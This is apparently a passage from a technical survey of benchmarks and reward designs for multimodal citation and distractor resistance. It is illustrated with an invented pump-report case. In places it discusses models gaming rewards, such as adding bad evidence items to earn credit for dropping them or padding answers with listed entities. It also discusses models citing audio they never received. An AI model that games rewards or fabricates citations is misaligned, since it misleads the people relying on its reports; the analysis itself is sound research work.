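*MCITEBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 3,000 questions drawn from 1,749 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference with public reviews. Two thirds of the questions come from reviewers, and the authors' replies serve as reference answers. These replies often point to a table or section, which annotators found in the paper and marked as gold evidence. GPT-4o wrote the other questions, which ask for a fact found in one place. The model being tested receives only five items, including distractors from the same paper, so it has little to search.

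Hu and colleagues use GPT-4o to judge whether the cited items support the answer, and they also measure whether those items exactly match the gold items. On reviewers' questions with one gold source, GPT-4o scored 84.2 for support but matched the gold source only 24.5% of the time. Some of its sentences may have been well supported without addressing the question. The gold evidence may be incomplete, since an author replying to a reviewer has no reason to list every relevant table. The support score may also be too high, because GPT-4o judged its own responses.

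They also report that models cite text more reliably than figures and tables. For example, a model might read a value from a chart but cite a paragraph that discusses the chart without giving the value. The models they tested all date from 2024, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Right answers with wrong citations

Zhou and colleagues test citation in much longer inputs. The 2026 revision of MMLongCite has 2,280 examples from eight existing datasets, each of which serves as one task. Inputs fall into four length bands, the shortest ending at 16,000 tokens and the longest at 128,000. The model has to cite one to three items after every sentence, and GPT-5.2 judges both the answers and the citations. The videos are frames without sound, so this test could not include the remark in V7.

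The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the 28 models, with F1 as the citation score.

| Tasks | Gemini-3-Pro: answers | Gemini-3-Pro: citations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: answers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: citations | Gemma-4-E4B: answers | Gemma-4-E4B: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 80.9 | 83.4 | 46.1 | 28.6 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| Several sources | 85.9 | 84.0 | 52.6 | 33.1 | 42.8 | 67.9 |
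| Visual grounding | 87.3 | 75.1 | 51.2 | 17.9 | 54.3 | 45.3 |
| Video frames | 85.3 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 38.9 | 45.5 | 65.0 |

Most models do better on answers than on citations. Gemma-4-E4B does better on citations, both on video and in the two document groups. Not all small models make up citations for answers they get right, so training probably matters as well as size.

The widest gap in the table, 51.2 against 17.9, is partly due to guessing. Half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer score for visual grounding comes from the yes-or-no questions of Visual Haystack. The model scored 52.6 there, close to chance, and when it guesses correctly it has no evidence to cite.

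On MM-NIAH, the open model GLM-4.6V scored 95.6 for answers but only 29.5 for citations. The needles were invented, so the model could not have learned them in training. It almost certainly found them and then cited the wrong item numbers. Even Gemini-3-Pro scored much lower for citations (72.1) than for answers (97.8). These results suggest that finding evidence and giving its correct number are partly separate skills, so rewarding right answers may not teach a model to cite.

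In one example, from what appears to be a trial transcript, the model correctly answers that the code for "roadblock" is 524 but cites items 2447 to 2449 instead of the supporting pages, items 32 and 33. Zhou and colleagues classify this as a hallucinated citation, though the model may have used page numbers printed on the transcript. The pump report could cause the same confusion if P37, the 37th page of the file, had "35" printed at the bottom.

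Some correct answers with bad citations come from the model's memory rather than the documents. When Zhou and colleagues asked the questions without the documents, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 5.0 and 16.6 on the four document datasets, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B between 8.4 and 20.0.

Annotators also sorted 120 failures from each of two Qwen2.5-VL models. The answer was right but the citations were wrong in 17.5% of the 7B model's failures and 9.2% of the 72B model's. The model cited at least one correct item but answered wrongly in 48.3% of the 7B model's failures and 77.5% of the 72B model's. Because the 72B model fails less often overall, its higher percentage doesn't mean that it misreads evidence more often.

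The precision rule can be too harsh on video. A citation gets credit only if the claim loses its support when the judge removes that citation. If a model cites two neighbouring frames that show the same thing, removing either one leaves the claim supported, so both score 0. Under ALCE's rule, both would get credit because each supports the claim by itself. The stricter rule suits a test of whether a model can cite the fewest sufficient sources, but using it as a reward could teach a model to leave out useful corroboration.

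### Longer inputs, reasoning and stitched pages

Citations usually get worse faster than answers as the input grows. The table shows how much scores change between inputs of up to 16,000 tokens and inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Tasks | Gemini-3-Pro: answers | Gemini-3-Pro: citations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: answers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document | +1.3 | −0.7 | −5.6 | −23.0 |
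| Several sources | −1.7 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −35.3 |
| Visual grounding | −7.9 | −20.5 | −21.1 | −26.7 |
| Video frames | +3.8 | −1.9 | +0.6 | −0.8 |

On documents, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's citation scores fell by 23 to 35 points, while its answer scores changed too little to rule out chance. A developer who tracked only answer scores would miss most of this decline. Visual grounding was the hardest task group for Gemini-3-Pro. Zhou and colleagues point out that the images in this group use few tokens each, so an input of the same length contains more items to choose from.

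The video results may not be as stable as the paper describes, because each length band has only 80 video questions. The 95% confidence interval for the change in Gemini-3-Pro's video citations runs from −10.3 to +6.6 points, so a substantial decline is still possible.

When a model reasons before answering, its citations may support fewer of its claims. Turning on reasoning raised MiMo-VL-7B-RL's answer scores by 1 to 6 points across the four groups but lowered its citation recall by 1 to 23 points. Its precision rose in two groups and fell in the other two, although Zhou and colleagues write that reasoning consistently improved it.

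Much of the drop in recall could come from sentences without citations, which lower recall but not precision. If each cited sentence had exactly one citation, dividing recall by precision would give the share of sentences with a citation. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL on video, that share would fall from 80% to 45% with reasoning on. The drop in recall is avoidable, since GLM-4.6V improved both precision and recall in all four groups.

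Another version of the test stitches several source images into one large image. The model must then find the part that contains the evidence and cite the number of the original image. These are the results on LongDocURL, a set of questions about long documents.

| Model | Score | Separate pages | 4 pages per image | 16 pages per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | Answers | 85.8 | 85.3 | 70.3 |
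| | Citations | 87.1 | 84.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Answers | 65.0 | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| | Citations | 56.9 | 33.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Answers | 63.1 | 59.5 | 55.0 |
| | Citations | 57.4 | 26.4 | 30.4 |

The two Qwen models lost about 4 points on answers and 23 to 31 on citations when each image held four pages. They could still read most of the pages but no longer number them correctly. Zhou and colleagues checked that almost none of the stitched images exceeded the Qwen models' size limits. They report no such check for Gemini-3-Pro, so some of its drop at 16 pages may come from lost resolution.

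A trainer can avoid much of this difficulty by supplying each page separately with its number beside it. Security footage and medical scans may come as grids, and a citation to a grid would need to identify a region as well as an image.

### Scoring claims about video and sound

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, require each citation to give both a modality and a time, such as (audio, 0:42–0:46). They call their benchmark MuRGAT. It scores a response in four steps:

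1. Gemini-3-Pro picks out the verifiable sentences, which describe something a person could see or hear in the source. It leaves out reasoning such as "Therefore, option A is correct."
2. Gemini-3-Flash replaces pronouns with names and splits each cited sentence into atomic facts. Each fact normally keeps all the citations of its sentence.
3. Gemini-2.5-Flash receives the cited segments and judges whether together they establish each fact, and which of them are relevant. These judgments give recall, precision and their F1, which the paper calls attribution.
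4. A program multiplies attribution by coverage, the share of verifiable sentences with at least one citation.

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{verifiable sentences with a citation}}{\text{all verifiable sentences}} \times F_1$$

Coverage is necessary because the program computes attribution only from cited sentences. Without it, a model could make ten claims, cite a source for only the easiest one and get a perfect attribution score.

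Here is how the steps would score an invented response to the pump question, if the format also allowed page numbers.

| Sentence | Verifiable | Atomic facts | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The table lists 12 installed pumps (visual, P37)." | yes | 1 | 1 |
| "The crew took two out in November and did not return them (visual, 31:10–31:40)." | yes | 2 | 0 |
| "The engineer is sitting at a table." | yes | no citation | – |
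| "Therefore, 10 were in service." | no | – | – |

Two of the three verifiable sentences have a citation, so coverage is 2/3. One of the three facts has support, and each fact has one citation, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1/3. The score is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.22. Changing "visual" to "audio" in the second sentence would raise it to 0.67.

The last sentence, which gives the answer, doesn't affect the score. A response that subtracted wrongly and concluded that 11 pumps were in service would get the same score. If the score were used as a reward, it would therefore need a separate term for the final answer.

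### What the scores include

Wan and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two datasets. WorldSense mostly requires a model to recognise what happens in a video and its soundtrack, while Video-MMMU uses professional educational videos with many figures and graphs. Models either cited sources while answering or added citations in a second pass.

| Model | Citations added | WorldSense: score | WorldSense: right answers | Video-MMMU: score | Video-MMMU: right answers |
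|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | while answering | 64.4 | 66.2% | 56.9 | 86.0% |
| | afterwards | 69.2 | 67.0% | 44.1 | 86.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | while answering | 51.7 | 70.0% | 41.8 | 86.0% |
| | afterwards | 65.2 | 71.4% | 36.9 | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | while answering | 25.5 | 48.0% | 17.5 | 55.0% |
| | afterwards | 69.4 | 50.0% | 42.3 | 53.0% |

The paper gives 69.2 and 56.9 as the best scores, both from Gemini-3-Flash. But Qwen3-VL-Instruct scored slightly higher on WorldSense, at 69.4, even though it can't process sound and answered only half the questions correctly. It could earn that score by accurately describing visible details that had little to do with the question, much as a text model can pad its answer with trivial claims.

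On Video-MMMU, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash answered the same share of questions correctly when citing as they went, but Pro's overall score was 15 points lower. The gap comes from missing citations, since Pro cited only 63% of its verifiable sentences and Flash cited 88%. Wan and colleagues instead see the gap as a sign that stronger models often answer from memory and invent the supporting citations, but Pro's attribution was slightly higher than Flash's, at 67.3 against 64.5.

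Adding citations afterwards helped all three models in the table on WorldSense but hurt both Gemini models on Video-MMMU. Many steps in the Video-MMMU answers come from knowledge of the subject, and in the second pass a model tended to attach these steps to an introductory frame or an unrelated diagram. Trainers who use this method to create fine-tuning examples would therefore need to check the citations on reasoning-heavy questions.

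Vision-only models also cited audio they had not received. On Video-MMMU, 185 of the 586 citations (31.6%) that Qwen3-VL-Thinking gave while answering were to audio, and the judge accepted only about a fifth of these. On WorldSense, Qwen3-VL-Instruct's audio citations had a precision of 58.5%, about the same as Gemini-3-Pro's 58.2%. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-VL-Instruct gave only 58 such citations. A correct audio citation does not show that a model used the sound, because a vision-only model can make one when subtitles show the words or someone is visibly speaking.

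Models that can process audio also cited it less accurately than visual content. On Video-MMMU, Gemini-3-Pro's precision was 72.8% for visual citations and 41.5% for audio. Some of this difference may come from the scoring. If a slide shows what the lecturer is saying and the model cites both, the judge may mark the audio as unnecessary.

### Thinking longer and writing programs

More thinking affected the two Gemini models differently on WorldSense.

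| Model and thinking effort | Coverage | Attribution | Score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, minimal | 98.9 | 70.5 | 69.7 | 70.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, high | 95.9 | 66.5 | 64.4 | 66.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, low | 69.9 | 64.2 | 45.6 | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, high | 78.3 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 70.0% |

Gemini-3-Pro's score rose almost entirely because it added citations to more of its sentences, while its attribution barely changed. This suggests that Pro was following the instruction to cite more often. It gives less support to Wan and colleagues' proposal that stronger models are better able to align their reasoning with evidence. On Video-MMMU, more thinking again raised Pro's coverage and left its attribution nearly unchanged, while Flash's score stayed between 55 and 57.

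Wan and colleagues also had Gemini-3-Flash answer by writing and running a short program. One function finds an event, another describes the segment, and a third combines the descriptions into an answer without access to the video. After each step, a check tests whether the input evidence supports the output. The four versions they tried differed in the style of the program and in whether the model named the times itself or searched for them.

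Compared with Gemini-3-Flash citing as it answered, the four programs raised the average WorldSense score by 9.6 points but lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. The best-cited version scored 76.4 but answered only 60.0% of questions correctly. The last function may explain part of the drop in accuracy, because it can't recover anything the descriptions omit. In the pump case, if the description of V7 said only "an engineer discusses pump maintenance", the function couldn't recover the two missing pumps.

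The best program also compares less favourably with having Gemini-3-Flash add citations in a second pass. That method scored 69.2 on citations and kept accuracy at 67.0%, so the best program was 7.2 points higher on citations but 7.0 points lower on answer accuracy. Adding citations in a second pass and then filtering out the bad ones may be the better way to produce training examples from this kind of video.

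### The judge as a possible reward

The high correlation between MuRGAT's automatic score and human scores is weak evidence of how well its judge interprets visual and audio input. The paper's introduction reports 0.84 as the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. The detailed results instead give 0.86 for the Pearson correlation and 0.84 for the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings.

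The correlations for the parts of the score are very different.

| Part of the score | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.97 |
| Attribution precision | 0.65 |
| Attribution recall | 0.59 |
| Whole score | 0.86 |

Coverage depends only on which sentences need a citation and which have one, and a program can check which have one. The judge needs to see or hear the source only for attribution, where the correlations are much lower. On single facts, the chosen judge had an F1 of 72.9 against human labels, compared with 73.1 for the best judge tested.

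This matters for GRPO because if all eight responses to a prompt cite every verifiable sentence, their coverage is identical and their scores can differ only in attribution. Large differences between the four models in the human study also raise the correlation for the whole score. In training, all the responses in a group come from one model, so they are usually more alike and harder to rank.

Suppose a judge is wrong about a quarter of all facts at random, and it scores two responses of 25 facts each, one with all 25 supported and the other with only 20. The better response would get the higher reward about three times in four, so training could still progress, although slowly. Errors that follow a pattern, such as accepting any segment in which someone is talking, are a greater risk.

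A judge can also be too generous and still correlate highly with human scores, since doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. On Video-MMMU, human annotators gave Gemini-3-Pro 16.3, while the automatic method gave it 41.8. On WorldSense the two scores were close, at 49.7 and 51.7. The gap on Video-MMMU is a reason to test for leniency, but it doesn't prove it, because the human and automatic scores come from different questions and people scored only ten questions per dataset.

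The whole human sample is 80 responses, with four models each answering the same 20 questions. Wan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.91 for the Spearman correlation, which may be too narrow if it treats responses to the same question as independent. Annotators agreed with each other on 86.1% of support judgments, so the human labels also contain some noise. In a separate check, the researchers agreed with 47 of 50 automatic judgments, and the other three involved unclear time boundaries.

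Judges seem more reliable on still images and sampled frames. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's scores with those of three human annotators on 160 responses from two models. The Spearman correlations for citation precision and recall were between 0.90 and 0.93. They also tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that a trainer could run locally.

| Judge | Responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B: precision, recall | Responses from Doubao-1.6: precision, recall |
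|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.82, 0.85 |

The open judge did better than the other judge on the weaker model but clearly worse on the stronger one. If this holds more generally, the judge would become less reliable as training improved the model, so people would need to recheck its decisions during training. For video with sound, the open judges that Wan and colleagues tested were far behind Gemini. Two versions of Qwen3-Omni scored only 57.8 and 58.7 F1 on single facts.

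### Training with cross-modal citations

The three benchmarks only measure citations, and little published work appears to use cross-modal citations as a reward. One example is *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains an agent that searches for material and crops regions from images. Its reward combines answer accuracy and retrieval efficiency with two scores for visual citations. One measures how much of the gold region the agent's crops cover during the search, and the other measures the overlap between the final cited box and the gold box.

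Using different scores for the search and the citation makes sense. Suppose the row for installed pumps takes up a fortieth of P37. A crop of the whole page covers the row completely, which is enough during the search. As a final citation, the same crop would have an overlap of only 0.025, so the agent still has a reason to narrow it.

Neither citation score depends on the sentence attached to the citation. If the agent drew a perfect box around the row and wrote "21 pumps were installed", both scores would be perfect, and only the answer reward could penalize the mistake. The reward also covers only citations of image regions, so it would not train a model to cite the engineer's remark.

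*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes training a separate model to check the visual observations in a response and give feedback on each step. Such a verifier could help with misreadings, for example by rejecting "21 pumps" after checking the table. It would still need to check the page number, because the same observation could be cited to P12.

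The training data also has to make the model use the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewarded vision-language models for correct answers but trained them without visual information. When given images at test time, these models still improved about half as much as normally trained models at 3 billion parameters, and nearly four fifths as much at 7 billion. In another experiment, adding a caption that answered the training question cut the gain from training by nearly two thirds, though the images and the reward stayed the same.

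A transcript could have the same effect on audio citations. If the pump case included a timestamped transcript, a model could read the engineer's words and write "(audio, 31:10–31:40)" without processing any sound. The citation would be correct and earn full credit. To train a model to use the audio itself, the trainer would have to leave the transcript out of at least some examples and choose questions that the pictures alone can't answer.

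## Whether distractors were left out

A response can cite the right source for every claim and still get its answer from the wrong one. "Leaving out a distractor" can mean three different things:

- The response does not cite the distractor.
- The model does not keep the distractor in its working notes, if the method has it write any.
- The distractor does not influence the answer, so the answer would be the same if someone removed or changed it.

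A program can check the first two by comparing item numbers with a list, but not the third.

A response can pass one of these checks and fail another. Response D in the first section cites only P37 and V7, but the model took its 10 from P12. If a response says "P12 also gives 10, but for 2023", the model has cited a distractor without being misled by it. Penalizing every cited distractor would discourage such useful remarks. Yu and colleagues found that their quotation reward did not increase irrelevant citations, but this result covers only the first of the three checks.

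### From random filler to near-duplicates

Distractors differ in how much a reader has to notice to reject them. P20, P44 and P58 below are more invented pages from the pump report.

| Distractor | Example | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Random filler | P58, the canteen's opening hours | The topic |
| Same topic | P20, a policy on pump maintenance | It gives no number of pumps |
| Different entity | I4, 12 pumps at another plant | The plant |
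| Different year | P12, 10 pumps in service in 2023 | The date |
| Different unit | P44, 10 pump sets of two pumps each | What the number counts |

The answer a distractor suggests also matters. P44 suggests 10, as P12 does, so a final-answer reward gives full marks to a model that relies on P44.

A small share of hard distractors can cause most of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept the input length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, which were passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. The other passages were either random or one repeated filler text. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy as the share of hard distractors rose from 0% to 100%, and in one setting 58% of that loss occurred between 0% and 10%. The pattern held in most settings but not all, and each data point is based on only 200 questions.

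Their explanation is that all passages compete for a fixed total of attention. If a hard distractor attracts $k$ times as much attention as an easy one, and a share $p$ of the distractors are hard, the correct passage keeps roughly this fraction of the attention it would otherwise get:

$$\frac{1}{1+p(k-1)}$$

In their example with 100 distractors, making 10% of them hard cuts attention to the correct passage by 76%, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 33. Making all of them hard cuts it by 97%, only 21 points more. The formula implies that removing half of the hard distractors helps little. In their filtering experiments, most of the gain came from shortening the input, and removing hard distractors helped substantially only when almost none remained.

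*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on the single strongest distractor. If each distractor independently has a 1% chance of outcompeting the evidence, the chance that none of 100 does is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. In the paper's tests at a fixed length, distractors in the same format as the target lowered accuracy most. As with Liu's secret codes, a test with such distractors is fair only if the question specifies which of the similar facts to report.

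### Distractors from a search agent

Training requires many hard distractors, and random documents are too easy to dismiss. In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take distractors from the records of a search agent. They follow links between Wikipedia articles for eight steps, then have a language model write a question that requires every article on the path. The agent tries each question five times, and they keep one successful attempt.

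Documents that the agent opened but did not cite become tier 1, the harder distractors. Search results that it never opened become tier 2. A program adds tier 1 to the gold passages, fills the remaining space up to 128,000 tokens with tier 2, and shuffles everything. The training set has 2,815 questions.

In the pump case, P12 would probably be in tier 1, because an agent would open a page about pumps in service and then notice the year. The maintenance log on P51 could also be in tier 1 if the agent read it but cited V7 for the removals, so an uncited document is not necessarily a distractor.

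That mistake does little harm here, because the reward does not penalise the use of distractors. It gives credit for naming the gold entities, the people, places and things along the path to the answer. If $r_{\text{ent}}$ is the share of these that the response names, divided by the highest share in its group, the reward for a correct answer is

$$r = 0.7 + 0.3\,r_{\text{ent}}$$

and a wrong answer gets 0. Zhang and colleagues' rubric reward for search agents has the same form, but it also requires cited support for each statement.

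The reward is higher for responses that include the right evidence, even if they also include the wrong evidence. If the pump question's gold entities were the installed pumps and the two removed ones, a response based only on P12 would get 0.7, and one that combined P37 and V7 would get 1. A response that mentioned all three sources but took its answer from P12 would also get 1.

Lin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same questions with four different sets of distractors to measure their effect. They averaged scores from five tests, including AA-LCR, which has 100 questions about real documents.

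| Distractors in training | Share that mention a gold entity | AA-LCR | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 33.2 | 53.3 |
| Random documents | 1.4% | 34.2 | 55.7 |
| Results of one search | 15.0% | 34.2 | 56.7 |
| Agent's documents, chosen at random | 42.2% | 35.5 | 57.4 |
| Agent's documents, tier 1 first | 50.0% | 41.8 | 59.0 |

Scores rise as the distractors get harder. The 1.6-point gain from putting tier 1 first is less certain, since about four fifths of it comes from AA-LCR. Lin and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each training run, which probably makes all the trained scores a little too high.

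Hard distractors did little without the added reward. The table shows averages over the same five tests for models trained with tier 1 first.

| Model | Before training | Answer-only GRPO | With entity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 42.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.3 | 53.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.7 |

The strongest result comes from the 4B model, which gained 5.7 points with the entity reward but only 0.4 from answer-only training. The other two models gained much less from the entity reward. The 30B model scored 63.3 when trained with answer rewards on either of two older datasets.

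Giving wrong answers the entity credit too lowered the 4B model's average to 57.1, and Lin and colleagues found that it encouraged the model to list entities. Even when only right answers received the credit, responses grew longer during training. Around step 120, many reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer and so received no reward. The model then wrote shorter responses.

One of their examples, which involves a near-duplicate, is a question about "medium-sized" firms with 450 employees. The source gives 18.0% for all businesses and 37.6% for those with 200 to 999 workers. The answer-only model answered 18.0%. The model trained with the entity reward placed the firms in the 200 to 999 category and correctly answered 37.6%.

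### Rewarding changes to the notes

Gao and Marttinen's MAVEN rewards a model for discarding a distractor. The model edits a list of evidence before answering. It can add an item, drop one, or link two by explaining how they support the answer together. It can do these in any order, with at most seven additions, three drops and four links, and can keep up to six items.

After each addition or drop, a fixed verifier scores the list. The score has the same form as the quotation reward of Yu and colleagues, but it uses the verifier's loss on the gold answer instead of on a quotation. If $\ell(Q,E)$ is the average loss per token on that answer when the verifier reads only the question $Q$ and the listed evidence $E$, the value of the list is

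$$V(E) = \frac{\ell(Q,\varnothing)-\ell(Q,E)}{\ell(Q,\varnothing)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the loss is 2.0 with an empty list and 0.4 with P37 and V7, then P37 and V7 together have a value of 0.8. Evidence that makes the correct answer less likely has a negative value.

The reward for dropping item $e$ is the resulting change in value, limited to between −0.3 and 0.3:

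$$\rho_{\text{drop}} = \text{clip}\big(V(E\setminus\{e\})-V(E),\,-0.3,\,0.3\big)$$

Suppose the list contains P37, V7 and a caption of I4, and its value is 0.6 because the caption makes 12 seem more likely. Dropping the caption raises the value to 0.8 and gives a reward of 0.2. Dropping P37 would lower the value and give a negative reward.

Additions need a second term, because P37 is of little use until the model has V7. If each has a value of only 0.1 alone, the item that the model adds first seems almost worthless. MAVEN therefore gives hindsight credit to each item on the final list $E_F$, equal to the value that the list would lose without it:

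$$h(e) = \max\big(0,\;V(E_F)-V(E_F\setminus\{e\})\big)$$

The reward for an addition is 0.6 times the immediate change in value, limited as before, plus 0.4 times the hindsight credit. An item that the model later drops gets no hindsight credit.

| Addition | Immediate change | After limit | Hindsight credit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P37, added first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| V7, added second | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

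The reward for a link is the value of its two items together minus the value of each item alone. For P37 and V7, that is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6. The reward for a correct final answer is 1.

Each reward applies only to the tokens of its own action. GRPO compares additions with additions and drops with drops, so one response can be penalised for adding I4 and rewarded for dropping it. A model could therefore add a bad item just to earn credit for removing it, but the negative reward for the addition and the limit of three drops both discourage this.

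On LongBench v2, MAVEN scored 36.6 with LLaMA-3.1-8B, 43.5 with Qwen2.5-14B and 48.8 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. These scores are 4.6 to 5.3 points above those from answer-only training and 3.2 to 4.0 above those of the best version trained to match gold lists. MAVEN also had the best average on LongReason and RULER for every model. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter verifier with a 7-billion-parameter one changed the overall scores on LongBench v2 by at most 0.2 points.

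Gao and Marttinen also examined the final lists for 150 held-out questions. They define sufficiency as the share of gold passages that appear on the list, and distractor retention as the share of listed items that are distractors. A list of P37, V7 and P12 would have a sufficiency of 100% and a retention of 33%. MAVEN's sufficiency rose to over 85%. They plot retention but don't state its value in the text. They report that it was clearly lower than with the gold-list reward, and highest when they removed the drop reward.

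### A distractor that contains the right answer

MAVEN's value measures how much the evidence helps to predict the answer, which is not the same as whether the evidence supports it. P12 contains "10" next to the words "in service", so it can make the verifier much more confident in the correct answer. How much depends on whether the verifier takes the year into account. Suppose it mostly overlooks the year and gives these values:

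| Evidence list | Value |
|---|---|
| P37 and V7 | 0.8 |
| P12 | 0.7 |
| P37, V7 and P12 | 0.9 |

Adding P12 to an empty list and keeping it earns 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, as much as adding V7 and more than adding P37. If these were the only three additions in a group, their average reward would be 0.42, so the update would make the model more likely to add P12 and less likely to add P37. Dropping P12 from the full list would earn −0.1. If another response in the group earned a positive reward for dropping I4, training would make the model less likely to drop P12.

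The published results do not cover this case well. Gao and Marttinen discarded distractors that contained the gold answer when they built two thirds of their training data and the 150 held-out questions. The other third of the training data uses whole documents from Chen and colleagues' data, and the filters described for it examine only the gold passages. A page like P12 could therefore remain in those documents.

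Excluding such distractors prevents the wrong reward but does not teach the model to reject them. Gao and Marttinen also tried scoring the gold answer against similar wrong answers instead of all possible text, which raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 43.5 to 44.1. This would not solve the problem either, because P12 also makes 10 more likely than 12.

A better repair would be to score each list on two versions of the question and take the lower score as the list's value. In the second version, the trainer changes the number of installed pumps in the table on P37 from 12 to 15, so the correct answer becomes 13. P37 and V7 support the correct answer in both versions, but P12 still suggests 10, so including it no longer helps. Suppose the full list scores 0.9 on the original version and 0.5 on the altered one, while P37 and V7 alone score 0.8 on both. Dropping P12 then earns 0.3, the difference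 between 0.8 and 0.5.

The new number must be chosen carefully, because changing 12 to 14 would make the correct answer 12, which is also the answer I4 suggests. The method also doubles the number of verifier scores and requires the trainer to know which evidence to edit. If the distractors are already marked, it would be simpler to deduct a fixed amount for each one on the final list.

Neither repair guarantees that P12 didn't influence the answer, because the model can leave P12 out of its notes and still copy the number from it.

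### Testing influence directly

The most direct test is to change the distractor and see whether the answer changes. The table shows what three simple models would answer in the pump case.

| Input | Combines P37 and V7 | Copies P12 | Copies I4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| P12 replaced with neutral text | 10 | probably not 10 | 12 |
| P12 changed from 10 to 9 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| I4 replaced with a photograph of 9 pumps | 10 | 10 | 9 |
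| P37 and V7 removed | no answer | 10 | 12 |

Removing P12 would make the second model less accurate, so a tester looking only at accuracy might conclude that P12 was helpful. Changing the number in P12 is more informative, because an answer of 9 would show that the answer came from P12. The tester should also run the unchanged input more than once, since sampled answers vary by chance. If 6% of answers change between identical runs and 15% change after the edit, the edit probably accounts for only about 9 percentage points.

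In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without distractors on 11 datasets. They added either a random document, a random chat history or a hard distractor that a language model had written for the question. These are the scores on MuSiQue.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
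| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

The model that scored highest without distractors lost 50 points when hard distractors were added, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 13. Accuracy without distractors is therefore a weak predictor of resistance to them. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. A generated passage may also contradict the gold evidence, and the test then partly measures how a model handles conflicting sources.

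The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, overstates the effect on a typical task because it compares harmonic means, which a single score near zero pulls down sharply. With ordinary averages, the same model's drop is 45%.

As distractors became more similar to the question, the models used more reasoning tokens but gave fewer correct answers. Tools such as a retriever helped on clean inputs but hurt when there were distractors.

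Lee and colleagues then trained models with a reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked part of the response. A judge compares this part with the gold reference and gives 1 or 0. The table shows average scores with hard distractors.

| Model | No training | Answer-only | With evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
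| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The evidence reward added about two points for each model. The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but this seems to be an error, since the scores behind the printed average of 55.5 have a harmonic mean of 44.7. Higher scores with distractors don't prove that the distractors have less influence, because training may have improved the model on all inputs. Their influence has fallen only if the gap between scores with and without distractors has also shrunk.

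These comparisons leave out distractors like P12. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that could help with the question, and Gao, Chen and Huang removed passages that contained the answer. Removing them makes sense for measuring accuracy, but the results then don't show how often a right answer comes from the wrong passage.

All of this evidence also comes from text. A test with images would need matched pairs, such as two photographs of the other plant that show different numbers of pumps. Editing one photograph can leave traces that affect the answer, so the tester should make a harmless edit to the other too. For video, the tester could change a number in a distracting remark, but would have to change it in the soundtrack, the subtitles and any slide that shows it.

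### Abstaining when the evidence is missing

In the last row of the earlier table, the tester removes the gold evidence and leaves the distractors. The model should then abstain, which means saying that the input does not contain the answer. A model that copied P12 will still answer 10, and this time the reward can penalise it. The tester has to remove every valid source, including the maintenance log on P51 if it exists.

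*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports such a test with four models that answer legal questions from retrieved passages. In five versions of the input, the supporting passage and others on its topic were missing. The models correctly refused 81.9% of the time overall, and 95.0% when the remaining passages were random. Judging by the overall figures, the five versions count equally, so the other four average about 79%. Refusing is evidently harder when the remaining text looks relevant.

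A refusal rate is hard to interpret without the success rate on answerable questions, because a model that always refuses would score 100%. In the seven versions that included the evidence, the four models gave a correct, complete and fully supported answer 61.0% of the time. When the input contained only the supporting passage, the rate was 67.2%, so distractors explain only a small part of the failures.

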